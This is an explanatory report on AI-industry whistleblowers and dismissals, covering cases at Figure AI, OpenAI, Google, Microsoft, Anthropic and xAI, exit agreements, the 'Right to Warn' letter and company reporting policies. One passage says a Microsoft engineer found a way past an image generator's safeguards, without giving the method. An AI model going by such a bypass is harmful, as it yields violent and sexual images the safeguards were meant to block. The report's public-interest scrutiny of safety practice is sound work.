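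Gruendel's warnings, as the press describes them, were more concrete than Kim's. He says he told Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. One had already cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction, according to his complaint as quoted in Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025). That damage is easier for a jury to understand without expert help than a gap in how a chatbot treats racial groups, which takes statistics to explain.

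His second complaint was about investors. Figure had asked him to present a safety road map to two prospective investors, who then put money into a funding round that valued the company at $39 billion. He says Figure "gutted" the plan in the month the round closed, and his lawyers write that the change "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

Both complaints make it easier for Gruendel to name a law, because employers must by law protect their staff from injury and companies may not mislead investors. According to the law firm DDG, he claims wrongful termination in violation of public policy, which is essentially Kim's second claim, and relies on workplace safety as one of the policies. He wants lost pay, punitive damages, legal fees and compensation for harm to his reputation.

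Figure has given two reasons for dismissing the engineer. According to his lawsuit, it cited a "vague 'change in business direction'" at the time. Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, reported that after he sued, Figure said he had performed poorly. Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, a personal blog post, mentions that he had a favourable performance review in July, two months before the dismissal, and that Figure called the allegations falsehoods.

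If those accounts are right, Gruendel's lawyers will tell the jury that Figure changed its story. Figure could answer that managers often give a gentle reason when they dismiss someone and mention poor work only when they have to defend themselves. Kim's lawyers can't yet argue that xAI changed its story, because xAI hasn't publicly given any reason.

As of early December 2026, the press did not appear to have reported a verdict or settlement in Gruendel's case. A ruling on whether his warnings were legally protected would be somewhat useful to both sides in Kim's case, but a federal trial judge's reading of California law doesn't bind the state court in Santa Clara.

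### Two dismissals at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on an OpenAI safety team. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He gave it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, most of whom, he says, called it helpful. A few weeks later the company had a serious security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

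In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, the employee says HR gave him an official warning and that "the board hassled leadership about security". By his account, he was warned for taking his concerns to the board, which was about the most appropriate channel available because a board's job is to oversee management.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Information reported that the company suspected him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking, but could not say what either man had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said on a podcast that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He also said, as quoted by NDTV, that the company had made it "very explicit" that a security memo he had written was a major reason for his firing.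 OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

Woo and Palazzolo added that he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. His dismissal therefore has at least three possible reasons, and more than one could be true.

Aschenbrenner doesn't appear to have sued. If a manager really told him that the memo was a major reason for his firing, he would have had direct evidence of retaliation, which Kim has to infer from dates. But weak security isn't generally illegal, so section 1102.5 might not have protected the memo. OpenAI would also have argued that it would have fired him for the leak alone.

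Two months after he was dismissed, he published an essay on the future of AI that spread widely. He then started a hedge fund based on the essay's argument, and Fortune (2025) put the fund at $1.5 billion. His success is not a good guide to what other fired researchers can expect.

The second dismissal was in early January 2026, when OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. Some headlines call her a safety executive, which fairly describes her concerns but was not her title. She had opposed an "adult mode", announced by Altman in October 2025, that would allow sexual conversations with ChatGPT. She said she had worried about users' well-being and child safety, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026).

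OpenAI fired a safety vice president after she took a leave of absence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* summarises a Wall Street Journal story that relied partly on anonymous sources. OpenAI told her that she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". According to TechSpot, OpenAI said the decision had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

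Landymore called the affair "shady" in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. It may be, but the published facts establish only that the executive objected to a product and then lost her job. A colleague's complaint against her may have been valid, OpenAI may have used it to get rid of a critic, or both. The complaint and any investigation of it would decide a lawsuit, and OpenAI has published neither.

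### Google and Microsoft

Kim says that Ba proposed they part ways, so xAI could argue that it didn't fire him. Google and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had a similar dispute in December 2020. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their tendency to absorb racist and sexist language. Google wanted the paper withdrawn or its employees' names removed. Gebru asked for an explanation and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google didn't meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru said it had fired her.

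Neither side disputed most of the emails, but they disagreed about what had happened. If Kim's meeting with Ba left no written record, a jury could find his departure harder to classify than hers.

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, took his safety concerns outside the company and kept his job, at least while the affair was in the news. In late 2023 he found a way past the safeguards of OpenAI's image generator, which Microsoft also used. He reported it internally, then posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which he says Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about violent and sexual images from the company's own image tool. Within days Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about.

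Jones had an advantage over most people who warn about AI, because anyone could type in his prompts and see the pictures. He also wasn't working on the product, so he wasn't threatening his own supervisor's launch date.

### Leaving and saying why

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the initial training of models. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

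He had been at Anthropic for four months, although the headline on that report says he quit over what he saw in three years there. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). He was worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race will "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models.

Stanciuc (2026) summarizes Coxon's argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thinks the safety work at both companies is too weak for the pressure it is under, though he doesn't call it fake. He also thinks that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision by themselves.

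Coxon probably wouldn't qualify as a whistleblower under California's whistleblower law, although Axios called him one in its headline. He reported no violation and says he saw no one cut corners. His warning was a prediction about an industry, close to the general concern that xAI will say Kim was expressing. Coxon didn't need legal protection, since he had already resigned.

Two current Anthropic employees agreed with Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon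 introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Hubinger's reply resembles the remark Kim attributes to Ba, that "AI will kill us all anyway". Both men oversaw safety work, and both apparently thought catastrophe quite possible. Hubinger gave this as a reason for more safety work, while Ba, according to Kim, gave it as a reason for less.

Two researchers also resigned in the week of February 2026 when the news about Beiermeister broke and Ba left xAI. The two researchers said very different things, although it was easy to read the week's events as one wave of protest.

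Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter on 9 February. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI and from several connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organisation and in society. He said he might study poetry. He described no particular decision, product or broken rule that readers could check.

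Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, explained her resignation in The New York Times two days later. OpenAI had just begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig objected that people tell the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and that a company dependent on advertising would have a growing incentive to exploit this, though she didn't think advertising was wrong in itself. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's stated rules and later ones to erode them. She suggested alternatives, such as charging businesses more to subsidise free users, or putting an independent body with real power in charge of the data.

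Of these three, Hitzig's criticism is the easiest to test, because readers can watch what OpenAI does with its advertisements. Jan Leike's earlier resignation may be the most relevant to Kim. Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent systems, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. Kim's claim about three people out of 200 is also a complaint about resources. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

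### How shares keep people quiet

Coxon resigned two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares. He pointed this out because people often suspect AI researchers of exaggerating the technology's power so that their own stock will gain value. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he attacked that company too.

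Shares can discourage criticism even if nobody at the company intends it, because employees who are fired for complaining lose the shares they haven't yet earned. For example, someone with $2 million in shares already earned and $1 million still to earn would lose the $1 million if the company fired them for speaking out. Once they have left, they normally have nothing more to lose, and they can criticise the company as long as they don't reveal its secrets.

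OpenAI's old exit agreements changed the second part of that calculation. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, could lose the shares they had already earned. In the example, the former employee now has $2 million at stake for life, more than they risked while working there.

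OpenAI could also apply pressure by deciding who took part in its share sales. The shares had no public market, so staff could sell them only in sales the company organised, and a former employee who was excluded could keep every share but be unable to sell any.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Very few people would give up that much, so a company that requires it of critics can't easily learn from them.

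Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would, that the provision should not have existed, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from the promise, so Kokotajlo could keep his shares.

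The threat probably worked even though OpenAI never carried it out, because a former employee deciding whether to speak to a journalist couldn't know that the company would back down.

Confidentiality agreements cover information, such as unreleased test results, while non-disparagement agreements cover opinions, even about widely known facts. AI companies have good reasons for confidentiality, since their methods are valuable and some details would help people misuse a model. But even a strict agreement can't lawfully stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities. A 2016 federal law protects people who give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report suspected law-breaking. In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from using such rights. OpenAI responded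 that its policies protected those rights.

Those exceptions, like section 1102.5, apply only to law-breaking. An engineer who thinks a model is legal but dangerous therefore has no clear right to tell anyone outside the company.

It is unclear what Kim signed. If xAI offered him severance pay, it would normally have asked him to give up any legal claims in return, so his lawsuit suggests that he refused such an offer or never received one. His demand for forfeited equity shows that he had something substantial to lose by angering Ba with his warnings, which makes them a little more credible.

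### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signatories argued that normal whistleblower law is not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated, a problem Kim also faced a year later.

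They asked companies to accept four principles:

- no contracts that forbid criticism over risks, and no use of earned shares to punish it
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- freedom for staff to discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against someone who publishes confidential information about a risk after the other channels have failed

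The fourth principle goes furthest, and companies would likely resist it because an employee could decide too quickly that the other channels had failed, or publish something that helps an attacker. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily, and said the fourth principle should apply only until a proper anonymous channel existed. OpenAI replied that it already had a hotline and agreed that debate was needed.

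The letter's first principle seems to have had the most effect. In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that his company had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. He wrote that Anthropic was removing them from its standard agreements and wouldn't enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns. No leading developer appears to have accepted the fourth principle.

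### What the companies promise now

| Company | Published promise | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A full policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, with an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation | Whether a warning about a lawful danger gets the same protection in practice as a report of misconduct |
| Anthropic | Anonymous reports of breaches of its safety framework, and no non-disparagement terms that would stop people raising safety concerns (October 2024) | Concerns about risks that the framework doesn't cover |
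| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation | Most questions specific to AI risk |
| xAI | Anonymous reports of breaches of its framework, with protection from retaliation (August 2025); only "employee escalation" since June 2026 | Who receives a report, and what protects the person who makes it |

In July 2025, two months before Kim's dismissal, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI, among the developers it graded, had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so only after the scandal over its exit agreements. The others presumably had internal policies that outsiders couldn't read. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, so the differences between companies may now be smaller than their public documents suggest.

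Publishing a policy lets a new employee, a journalist or a judge compare it with what the company did. However, xAI's published promise would not have covered Kim's reports of racial bias.

Anonymity also protects people less in a small team. If only three of xAI's 200 technical staff worked on safety training, a manager who received a detailed technical complaint about it would have few people to suspect. An outside organisation could help by collecting complaints from several companies and removing identifying details, which is roughly what the signatories of the open letter wanted. It would also need enough access to judge whether the complaints were right.

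There is little good public data on whether AI staff trust these channels. Open letters and social media posts come from people who have already decided to speak. A useful survey would ask those who haven't, and would have to persuade them that their employer would never see their answers.

### Where Kim fits

| Person | Concern | Whom they told first | Employer's answer | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
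| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Theft of secrets | Colleagues and leaders, then board members | He leaked a document; his concerns were not the cause | Dismissal, no known lawsuit |
| Gruendel, Figure AI | Robots injuring people | Chief executive and chief engineer | Poor performance | Dismissal, lawsuit after two months |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI | Sexual content and children | People inside OpenAI | Sex discrimination, which she denies | Dismissal, no known lawsuit |
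| Sharma, Anthropic | Values under pressure, several global crises | Unclear | None known | Resignation |
| Hitzig, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | Unclear | None known | Resignation |
| Coxon, Anthropic | A race to superintelligence | Unclear | No immediate comment | Resignation, over 100 million readers |
| Kim, xAI | Bias, misinformation, weapons | Supervisors | None known | Dismissal, lawsuit after almost nine months |

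Kim's legal case depends on his warnings being as specific as Gruendel's, but they are as broad as Coxon's. Mekelburg and Arroyo describe him as complaining repeatedly that xAI failed to prioritise safety, a complaint that could have appeared in any of the public resignations. His reports of racial bias seem closer to Gruendel's, since he says he found a defect in a product and reported it to the people responsible.

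Kim also waited longer than the others to make his accusation public, apparently almost nine months. Coxon gave his reasons at once, and Gruendel sued within about two months. The delay makes it easier for xAI to argue that Kim developed the accusation later, with help from lawyers and a new employer that campaigns on AI risk. But nine months is not long for an employment lawsuit, since people need time to find a lawyer, negotiate and look for work.

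SpaceX largely admitted dismissing its eight employees over their letter, but none of the employers in the table admits that a safety warning led to a dismissal. Few employers with legal advice would admit it even if it were true, so their denials are weak evidence either way.

These cases are not a reliable sample of what happens to AI staff who speak up. Suppose 40 people at one company raise safety concerns in a year. Managers act on the concerns of 30, ignore eight and dismiss two, who both sue. At a second company, managers dismiss ten out of 40 and pay all ten to sign confidential settlements. The press would report two cases of alleged retaliation at the first company and none at the second, although the second dismissed five times as many people.

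The known cases leave out some of the worst treatment, which settlements hide, and some of the best, because a manager who quietly delays a launch for another test doesn't make news. The reports that SB 53 requires won't fill this gap, since they will go to a company's own officers and directors. Without knowing how many people gave warnings and kept their jobs, nobody can calculate how risky it is to give one, at xAI or anywhere else.
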